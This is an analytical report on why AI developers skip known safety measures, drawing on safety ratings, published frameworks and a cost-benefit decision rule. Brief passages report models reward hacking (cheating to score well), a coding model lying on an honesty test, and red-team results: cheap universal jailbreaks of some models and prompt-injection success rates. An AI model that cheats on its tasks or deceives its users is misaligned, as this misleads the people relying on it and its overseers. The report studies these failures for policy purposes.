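# Why AI developers leave known safety measures unused

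## What it means to leave a known safety measure unused

AI developers take different precautions against the same dangers. Before releasing a new model, some companies test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, publish the results, and add separate programs to screen requests and answers. Others release models of similar ability with only some of these precautions, although the methods are mostly public and a competent engineering team could copy them. Possible explanations range from disbelief in the danger to fear of losing customers to a rival, and each calls for a different remedy.

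Models on sale in July 2026 differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four of them. It found no reusable way past the layered defences of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but got past the defences of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) also describes a layered defence, with dedicated filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse. But it says that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with such filters, which leaves open whether every user's requests pass through them.

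The models differ much less in what they can do. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% without its safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and write working exploits for known software flaws. Grok trails Fable 5 more clearly on office work, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. But the need for a misuse filter depends on a model's dangerous skills, and in hacking, at least, the gap is small.

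OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains models and gives away safety tools. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (maker of GLM) release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and then run or alter on their own machines. A *frontier developer* trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. A *fast follower* comes close to that level soon after the leaders reach it, and is often a younger or smaller organisation.

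### The measures in question

*Dangerous-capability tests* estimate how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, usually with the model's protections switched off. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It costs little to run once the training is done, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it.

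*Classifiers* are separate models or probes that screen requests, reasoning or answers for dangerous content. The Forum describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt a language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a model for that job, as Meta did with Llama Guard, Google with ShieldGemma and Anthropic with its Constitutional Classifiers. A linear probe, which is smaller than either, checks the main model's internal activations for patterns associated with harmful output. Refusal training and classifiers are both *safeguards*, technical barriers that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help.

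*Watermarking* puts a hidden signal into generated text, images or sound so that software can later tell where they came from. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes watermarking in its review of current harms, according to Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects*. *Securing model weights* keeps thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards. For its newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model.

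The remaining measures concern how a company governs itself and what it lets others see. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. *Outside audits* let independent testers check a developer's claims. For example, SpaceXAI gave third parties an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to measure its hacking ability, according to the company's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. A *system card*, or model card, reports a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. Almost every leading developer reports how capable its models are, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found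 reporting on safety and responsibility benchmarks sparse.

### Three conditions

A *known measure* is a safety practice that someone has described publicly and that at least one comparable developer already uses. *Non-adoption* is a developer's failure to use a known measure where it applies.

A known safety measure must be described well enough for a competent team to build its own version. If another developer already uses the measure, that shows it can work in a product with paying customers, which a research paper cannot show. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards follows the same principle and includes only defences that other frontier developers already run in production.

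Developers are "comparable" here if their models are similarly capable, regardless of nationality or release date. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Z.ai's safety measures should therefore be compared with those the leading developers used half a year earlier. The earlier date is only a limited excuse for Z.ai, because several developers had added input and output filters against weapons-related requests during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

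Developers have the most room to dispute whether a safety measure is relevant to their model. Safety frameworks usually require extra safeguards only after a model crosses some threshold of dangerous capability, and SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology falls below its threshold. If so, a lighter biological safeguard would not be an omission. But the developer sets the threshold and runs the test. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in 2025 and switched on stronger safeguards without definitive evidence that their models had crossed their thresholds. The better standard is what peers did when they were about equally unsure, so a reassuring result on a company's own test does not settle whether a safeguard is relevant.

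A developer may also address the same danger in another way. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that a later version of Grok 4.6 did better than any other model it had tested at refusing disguised dangerous requests while still helping with ordinary research. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* attributes this mainly to the model itself rather than to input classifiers. If that result holds up, it matters less whether a biology classifier covers every channel through which people use Grok 4.6, though the result provides no evidence about hacking.

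### Never, late, in part, dropped, or on paper

Developers can leave a safety measure unused to different degrees, and the clearest case is never adopting it. As of METR's December 2025 count, DeepSeek had published no safety framework, more than two years after the first American companies published theirs.

Late adoption is easier to miss than non-adoption because the record looks complete afterwards. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) refers to a Grok 4 card, so one existed by 19 September. The delay was shorter for Grok 4.5, whose release Axios reported on 8 July 2026 and whose card is dated 14 July. Even a short delay matters, because the card is meant to inform people before they rely on the model.

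Grok is also an example of partial adoption. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described an input filter for chemical and biological requests and listed real-time safety monitoring among the things the company still meant to explore. The filters on Grok 4.6 cover more kinds of harm, including cyber attacks, but run only on "some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the products and channels through which people reach the model. xAI therefore does have filters, but an attacker can choose a channel that lacks them.

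A developer can also drop a measure it once used. This probably happened with disclosure in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The average doesn't show which company withdrew what, and some of the fall could come from changes in which companies or practices the index covers.

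The hardest form to prove is adoption on paper only, where a company announces a measure that does little to limit what a determined user can get. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of an earlier generation of models, xAI claimed to have filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse without explaining what they were or how well they worked. Such vagueness proves little, since the same analysis found that Google DeepMind disclosed almost as little about classifiers it did use. Test results are better evidence. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful prompts under attack, which is hard to reconcile with how little FAR.AI needed to break it about two weeks later, though the two teams used different attacks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report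 from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, so the line between partial adoption and adoption on paper will often be a judgement call.

### Two hard cases

If a company keeps the method behind a safeguard secret, rivals who lack it are not leaving a known measure unused. They may be behind in research, which is a different failing. This would be the case if OpenAI published the results but not the details of the "new robustness safety training techniques" that it credits with making GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a measure is still known if the secret is only one company's version of something that others have described. Google DeepMind has said little about its classifiers, but that doesn't excuse other developers for not using any, because OpenAI and Anthropic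 have both published outlines of how theirs fit into a plan against misuse.

Downloadable models are a harder case. A classifier on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running on a private machine, and the person running it can leave out any filter that came with the weights. The third condition therefore fails, and the lack of a server-side classifier on a downloaded copy does not count as non-adoption.

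Releasing a model's weights excuses a developer from fewer safety measures than it first appears to. The developer can still run a classifier on its own website or paid service, where it works as it would on any other model. It can also test the model's capabilities, remove dangerous material from the training data, and publish a model card, since all of these happen before or at release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of what open-weight developers report about technical safety techniques, records "No Mention" in many categories for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. A missing mention is weak evidence about what a company did internally, but the company could have published the information. Developers can also train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, though this protection is less durable. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust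 to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so developers evidently have some control over how well their models resist misuse.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published its weights, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Before publication, Moonshot could have strengthened the safeguards on its own service or released the model in stages. Once it published the weights, it could no longer apply server-side measures to downloaded copies. The definition of leaving a measure unused therefore has to consider the developer's options on the day it decides to release the model. Otherwise, any company could avoid meeting the definition by making the measure impossible.

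### A simple decision rule

A rough rule helps to keep the possible causes apart. It is an expository simplification, and no developer is likely to make its decisions by filling in the numbers. A developer adopts a measure when

s × p × L × e > C + R + V

and only if it is able to carry the measure out. On the left is the benefit as the developer sees it: *p* is the probability of serious harm that it believes in, *L* the size of the loss, *s* the share of that loss that would fall on the developer itself, and *e* the fraction of the harm that the measure would prevent. On the right, *C* is the direct cost, *R* the ground lost to rivals, and *V* the value the developer places on whatever the measure takes away.

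| Cause of non-adoption | Definition | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in catastrophic risk | The developer thinks severe harm from its model very unlikely | low *p* |
| Doubt that the measures work | It accepts the danger but expects the measure to prevent little of it | low *e* |
| Direct cost and delay | The measure takes compute, staff, time or users, whatever rivals do | high *C* |
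| Competitive pressure | The measure costs ground only because rivals do without it | high *R* |
| Beliefs about openness, acceleration or censorship | The developer prizes something the measure restricts, such as free access to weights, fast progress or unfiltered answers | high *V* |
| Weak safety organisation | It lacks the staff, authority, tools or routines to do the work | the ability to carry it out |

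Neither *L* nor *s* has its own row. Both scale the benefit for everyone. *s* is usually well below one because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither the company's shareholders nor its customers.

In an invented example, a developer sees a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, a fifth of which would fall on the company. A safety measure would prevent half the harm, so its expected benefit to the company is 0.2 × 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.5, or $10 million. The measure would cost $5 million directly and another $20 million from falling behind rivals, and the developer has no objection of principle to it. Because the total cost of $25 million exceeds the benefit, the developer declines to use the measure. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

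| Change from the first case | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $25m | decline |
| Rivals adopt too (*R* = 0) | $10m | $5m | adopt |
| *R* = 0, but *p* = 0.1% | $1m | $5m | decline |
| *R* = 0, but *e* = 0.2 | $4m | $5m | decline |
| *R* = 0, but *V* = $6m | $10m | $11m | decline |
| *R* = 0, but no team able to run the measure | $10m | $5m | willing but unable |
| The developer bears the whole loss (*s* = 1), *R* still $20m | $50m | $25m | adopt |

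An outsider who sees only that the measure is missing cannot tell these cases apart. In the first case the cause is competition. In the third it is disbelief, and the developer would leave the measure unused even if every rival had adopted it. If the other figures are the same as in the first case, competition decides the outcome only when the developer puts the probability of harm between 0.5% and 2.5%. Outside that range its rivals don't affect its choice, and it declines the measure if its estimate is lower and adopts it if its estimate is higher.

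In practice, the terms are not fully independent. People who would have to bear *C* have a motive to understate *e*. Rivals can affect *e* as well as *R*, because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. A developer that cares about preventing the attack, and not only about its own liability, therefore benefits less from a safety measure when its rivals don't use it.

Non-adoption can also be *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes are present and each is sufficient alone, so removing one doesn't change the decision. Suppose the developer both estimates the danger at 0.1% and would lose $20 million to rivals by adopting the measure. If a regulator made every rival adopt it too, the developer would still be comparing an expected benefit of $1 million with a cost of $5 million. If a scientist instead persuaded the developer that the danger was ten times greater, it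 would be comparing a benefit of $10 million with a cost of $25 million. It would adopt the measure only if both the regulator and the scientist succeeded.

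## What outside ratings show about unused measures

Outsiders can often find out whether a developer uses a safety measure, even though they cannot watch it weigh the measure's drawbacks against its benefits. Several organisations now score developers on this. Some read the companies' written policies, some collect what the companies disclose, and others attack the models and count how many attacks succeed. A low score does not by itself prove that a company isn't using a measure, because the company may use it without mentioning it, or describe it in detail but run it badly.

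### Written promises

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that companies then published. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, and bases its 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security, for example), and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

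A framework gets 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention, 25% if it partly addresses it, 75% if it covers it in substantial detail and 100% if nothing is missing. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company may consider acting. Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

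These scores are very low, mostly because the criteria describe practices from older industries that no AI developer follows yet. Such practices aren't known measures in the sense used here, so most of the shortfall doesn't count as non-adoption. A more useful figure is the *peer ceiling*, the score a developer would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion. The researchers calculated it by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies reached on each criterion and combining those scores using the normal weights.

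Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted. One company scores 75% on the first and 10% on the second, another scores 10% and 50%, and a third scores 25% on both. Their overall scores are 42.5%, 30% and 25%. The peer ceiling is the average of the best scores on each criterion, 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%, well above any company's overall score.

In the real data the ceiling is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Even Anthropic, the top scorer, therefore leaves out measures that its peers have committed to. Good practice is also more scattered than one would expect from the ranking. Cohere scored highest, at 75%, on prioritizing the most severe and probable risks. xAI scored only 16% overall, but Stelling and colleagues credit it with the most concrete published account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Amazon scored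 74% on protecting its model weights, while xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero.

The ceiling is a rough figure. It leaves out anything that no company does, so a developer could in principle go higher. But the best of twelve scores will sometimes be one the researchers set too generously, which pushes the ceiling up. No company has tried to do all of these things at once, so nobody knows what that would require.

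| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, the group of measures that depends least on research. On having a senior executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75%, no other company scored above 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Other high-risk industries have long had both, so a lack of know-how doesn't explain why an AI company has no risk officer. Google DeepMind, which surely has enough technical skill, scored 12% on governance, the third lowest result.

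In risk analysis, by contrast, no company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The whole industry lacks this practice, so a developer without it is no worse than its peers in this respect.

Companies may do less than their frameworks promise, or more than they write down, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. xAI, for example, launched Grok 4 without a safety report, breaking a commitment in its own framework to share evaluation results. A score of zero therefore shows that a company has made no public commitment, but not what its engineers do in practice. Two details also affect the ranking. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

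### What companies disclose

Some raters look for evidence that companies kept their promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Apple scored 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

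The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Yet each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so a developer that matched the best company on each indicator would have scored 100%.

The eleven companies may have protected their weights without disclosing it, and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed practices. Companies have a good reason to keep their defences secret, since publishing the details could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own, so they have little to protect. On watermarking, the scoring overstated what companies did. The average was 92.2%, but many companies got full marks because they had no models that produce sound or images.

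The gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum is more informative. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes guidance that may help its members comply. But its members are also the larger developers of frontier models, and several of the other companies, including Apple and Palantir, are not comparable developers. The figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

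The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A to F. They graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

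| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (July) | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | no | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | no | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | yes | no |
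| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | no | no |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | no | no |

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28, for example, is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss, though between editions the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, in a domain where xAI got an F. The evidence for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ended on 8 November 2025, so the two editions are about seven months apart. An overall grade can also hide a retreat on one measure. Anthropic kept its C+ despite having weakened an earlier pledge to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened theirs.

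The four companies that didn't answer the survey hold the bottom four places. This could be because not answering lowers a company's score. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and reviewers may read an unanswered question as a missing practice. xAI answered for the previous edition, so not answering this time may account for part of its fall. But companies with more to report also have more reason to answer. Reviewers also criticized what xAI had published, saying that its dangerous-capability tests omitted AI research and development and that no procedure connected a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, a finding that a survey answer might have corrected.

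The views behind the ratings probably lower every company's grades, especially on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could use every known safety measure and still refuse to sign. These views explain the companies' ranking less well, because the same panel judged them all, and they don't affect whether a company has published a framework.

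American developers publish their own policies, while Chinese developers are subject to national laws, technical standards and official guidance, and so have less reason to write frameworks. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain so that they would take this into account, which seems to have helped the Chinese companies. In its comments on Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and not to the companies' own leadership. Counting the effects of regulation is fair when rating how safely a company operates, but it makes the grade a worse guide to what the company chose to do.

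The different rules don't excuse everything, either. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but failed to publish a framework. One of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had accepted the obligation voluntarily, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

Mistral, the French company in last place, is also among the six. It got an F in five of the index's six domains. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and developers like it can fairly complain that the index suits closed products better. For instance, one indicator covers protections that stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and a company can do little about that after releasing the weights. But publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from protecting whistleblowers or keeping a promise to write a safety framework. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and it got a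 C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F.

The institute's grades and SaferAI's scores are not independent evidence, because the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. Even so, the reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly above Meta in that domain, while Stelling and colleagues had placed Meta one point ahead. Differences this small depend on who reads a framework and which version they read.

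### Attacks on the models

A tester who attacks a model doesn't need to trust the company's documents. In its July 2026 comparison, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, covering weapons and hacking, against each of the four models. It counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak*, or reusable way past the safeguards, if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

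FAR.AI put the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above roughly $14,000. It inferred this lower bound from a failed search, so the figure doesn't show what breaking either model would actually cost. Of the two weaker models, Grok had more universal jailbreaks, with 448 found compared with 249 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, and a model that falls short lacks a defence that already works elsewhere. The standard comes closer than any other rating to measuring non-adoption, but it cannot distinguish a developer with no defence from one with a poor defence. Google DeepMind uses classifiers, so Gemini's result suggests partial or weak adoption rather than none.

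The result also describes the safeguards only at the time of FAR.AI's test. A developer could have fixed its filters a week later, or loosened them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models respond to biological requests. Scores on that test changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio took as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. The dollar figures also assume an attacker with little skill. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that an expert could probably find many more ways to get past the safeguards, and that FAR.AI held back some attacks.

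The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind third of nine companies in its index and praised its watermarking, but in FAR.AI's test Google DeepMind's result was far closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. The two results are compatible because an overall grade averages many measures together, and a company can watermark its images and test its models for dangerous skills while its defences against weapons requests remain weak. Readers who want to know about a particular measure therefore need the result for that measure.

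Two newer trackers, both from December 2026, allow a partial check on how developers rank. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks. On chemical weapons requests, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons requests, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI also did better than Google in FAR.AI's test, but that test used older models and different units, so the figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed. Attackers can also keep trying, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

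The ranking of models changes with the benchmark. Gray Swan measured *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to score well without doing its task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and two Claude models in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open-weight model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's model did badly even though the company had helped Gray Swan develop twelve of the benchmarks.

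OpenAI and Anthropic therefore stay near the top in most of these comparisons, and open-weight models tend to do badly. Google can come first or last depending on the model and the test. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8% of runs, so two Google models differ more from each other than most companies do. Reward hacking is also poor evidence of an unused measure, because it shows only that training went wrong somewhere. A failure to block weapons requests is better evidence, since it points to particular defences that other companies have.

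The second tracker, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), gives models credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests closed models through the developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it doesn't work well for ranking developers by the measures they leave unused, because a company like Moonshot gets no credit for any filter on its own website. Gray Swan is also a partner in the project, so agreement between the two trackers would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent trackers.

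### Scores without reasons

Even accurate ratings would show only which measures each developer lacks, not why. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for safety frameworks, although only Mistral had promised to publish one.

Security scores were also low in SaferAI's study. xAI and Naver scored zero for their descriptions of how they protect model weights, and Meta scored 10%. Perhaps xAI had no staff to spare for the work, Naver thought its models too weak to be worth stealing, and Meta saw little point in guarding weights when it had publicly released so many. These are guesses, but each reason corresponds to a different term in the decision rule, and all three would produce similar scores.

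Companies rarely explain why they leave measures out. SaferAI rates them on whether they justify excluding a category of risk from their frameworks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI systems that act or copy themselves on their own, because it considers the research on these dangers immature. That sounds like honest doubt about the risk, but the exclusion also saves Cohere the expense of testing for these dangers, and readers can't tell from the framework which reason mattered more.

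## How to tell a developer's real reason

A company that leaves out a safety measure can usually give a respectable reason at no loss to itself, even if that reason isn't the real one. For example, it can say that competition left it no choice when it actually thinks the danger is imaginary, or that the science is immature when it actually fears its rivals.

Outsiders can still learn something about a developer's real reason by giving more weight to evidence that would be hard to fake, and by looking for situations in which different reasons would lead to different behaviour.

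### Evidence by how hard it is to fake

Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it is worth doing only for someone who really has the motive it seems to show. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence on this principle, from the easiest to fake to the hardest. The order is approximate, and a sworn statement by a former employee can be stronger evidence than a leaked email.

| Evidence | What faking it would take | Typical bias |
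|---|---|---|
| Public statements | A press release | Leans towards what the audience of the day wants to hear |
| Published policies | Promises that outsiders can check against conduct | Describes plans, and gets vaguer once a law makes it binding |
| Spending and hiring | Money and staff | "Safety" can cover many kinds of work; shows priorities but not reasons |
| Lobbying and political donations | Money and goodwill, for a rule that may bind the company too | Favours rules that hurt rivals more |
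| Accounts of departing staff | A former employee willing to risk a career, or perjury if under oath | People who leave disagree more than those who stay, and each saw only a part |
| Conduct after circumstances change | Actually adopting the measure | Several circumstances usually change at once |
| Leaked or court-disclosed documents | Deceiving one's own colleagues in advance | Someone with an interest chose which pages to release |

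Developers' public statements change with the political climate. In a March interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Axios (2025) observed that the leading companies had stopped asking for regulation and begun to talk about growth and beating China. Eighteen months later Lehane was calling for mandatory rules. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

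Published policies are better evidence because a company can be caught breaking them. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher also describes how Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. This is ordinary legal caution, but it means that a company may do less than its voluntary policy says and more than its binding one requires.

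Hiring costs money, but a developer's staffing decisions can still be conflicting evidence of its reasons. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI closed two safety teams around 2024 and then hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. An outsider can't tell from either decision why OpenAI made it.

Former staff often know the reasons, but their accounts are hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true.

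### What each cause predicts

Each cause in the decision rule makes a developer respond to a different change in circumstances. If a developer's behaviour changes when one of those circumstances does, that is better evidence of its real reason than the explanation it gives.

| Cause | The developer should adopt when | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Rivals adopt | It supports a rule that binds everyone |
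| Direct cost and delay | The price falls | It uses cheap measures and skips expensive ones, whatever rivals do |
| Disbelief in catastrophic risk | It sees convincing evidence of danger | It skips measures against catastrophe but keeps those against everyday harm |
| Doubt that the measures work | Tests show that the measure works | It spends money on other defences against the same danger |
| Beliefs about openness, acceleration or censorship | Its doctrine changes | It refuses only the measures that conflict with the doctrine |
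| Weak safety organisation | It acquires staff, authority or outside help | It promises measures, then delivers them late, in part or not at all |

In practice, most of these predictions fit more than one reason. Suppose several rivals start to use a classifier and one developer follows. Competitive pressure may have held the developer back until then, but so may cost, if the rivals published their methods and brought the price down. Or the developer may have doubted that a classifier would prevent much harm while attackers could simply switch to another company's model. Outsiders learn more when a developer doesn't follow its rivals, because that is evidence that competition wasn't the only reason.

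A broken promise can also have more than one explanation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by mid-September the company had released three models without publishing a tier for any of them. A weak organisation would leave this gap, but so would a company that wrote the new framework only to satisfy the law and went on using its old one. OpenAI had tested the same models under its older Preparedness Framework, so it evidently has people who can do such work. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. The accusation comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog whose findings Gallagher's article also relies on, so the two reports aren't independent, but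 anyone can check whether the tiers are in the system cards.

One way to tell is to ask whether the missing work would have been difficult or expensive for the company. Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft safety framework consisting largely of placeholders, then missed its own deadline for the complete version by six months. Writing such a document costs little and gives nothing away to rivals, so the more likely causes are poor organisation or indifference.

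### The test of a binding rule

A rule that requires every developer to use a safety measure removes the competitive disadvantage of using it (*R* in the decision rule) but doesn't change a developer's other costs. A developer that only competition holds back should therefore want such a rule. If the real obstacle is cost, disbelief or doctrine, the developer should oppose the rule, because it would have to adopt a measure it doesn't want.

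California's SB 1047 was the first large test. The bill would have required developers of the biggest models to write safety plans and made them liable for serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

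This record appears to be evidence against competition as the main cause at OpenAI, Google and Meta, but a company can want a rule and still oppose a bill that is poorly drafted or covers the wrong models. A state law may also not apply to foreign rivals, in which case *R* falls but doesn't disappear. OpenAI argued in 2024 that rules for frontier models belonged in federal law, which is a reasonable position for a company that wants the same rule to apply to everyone.

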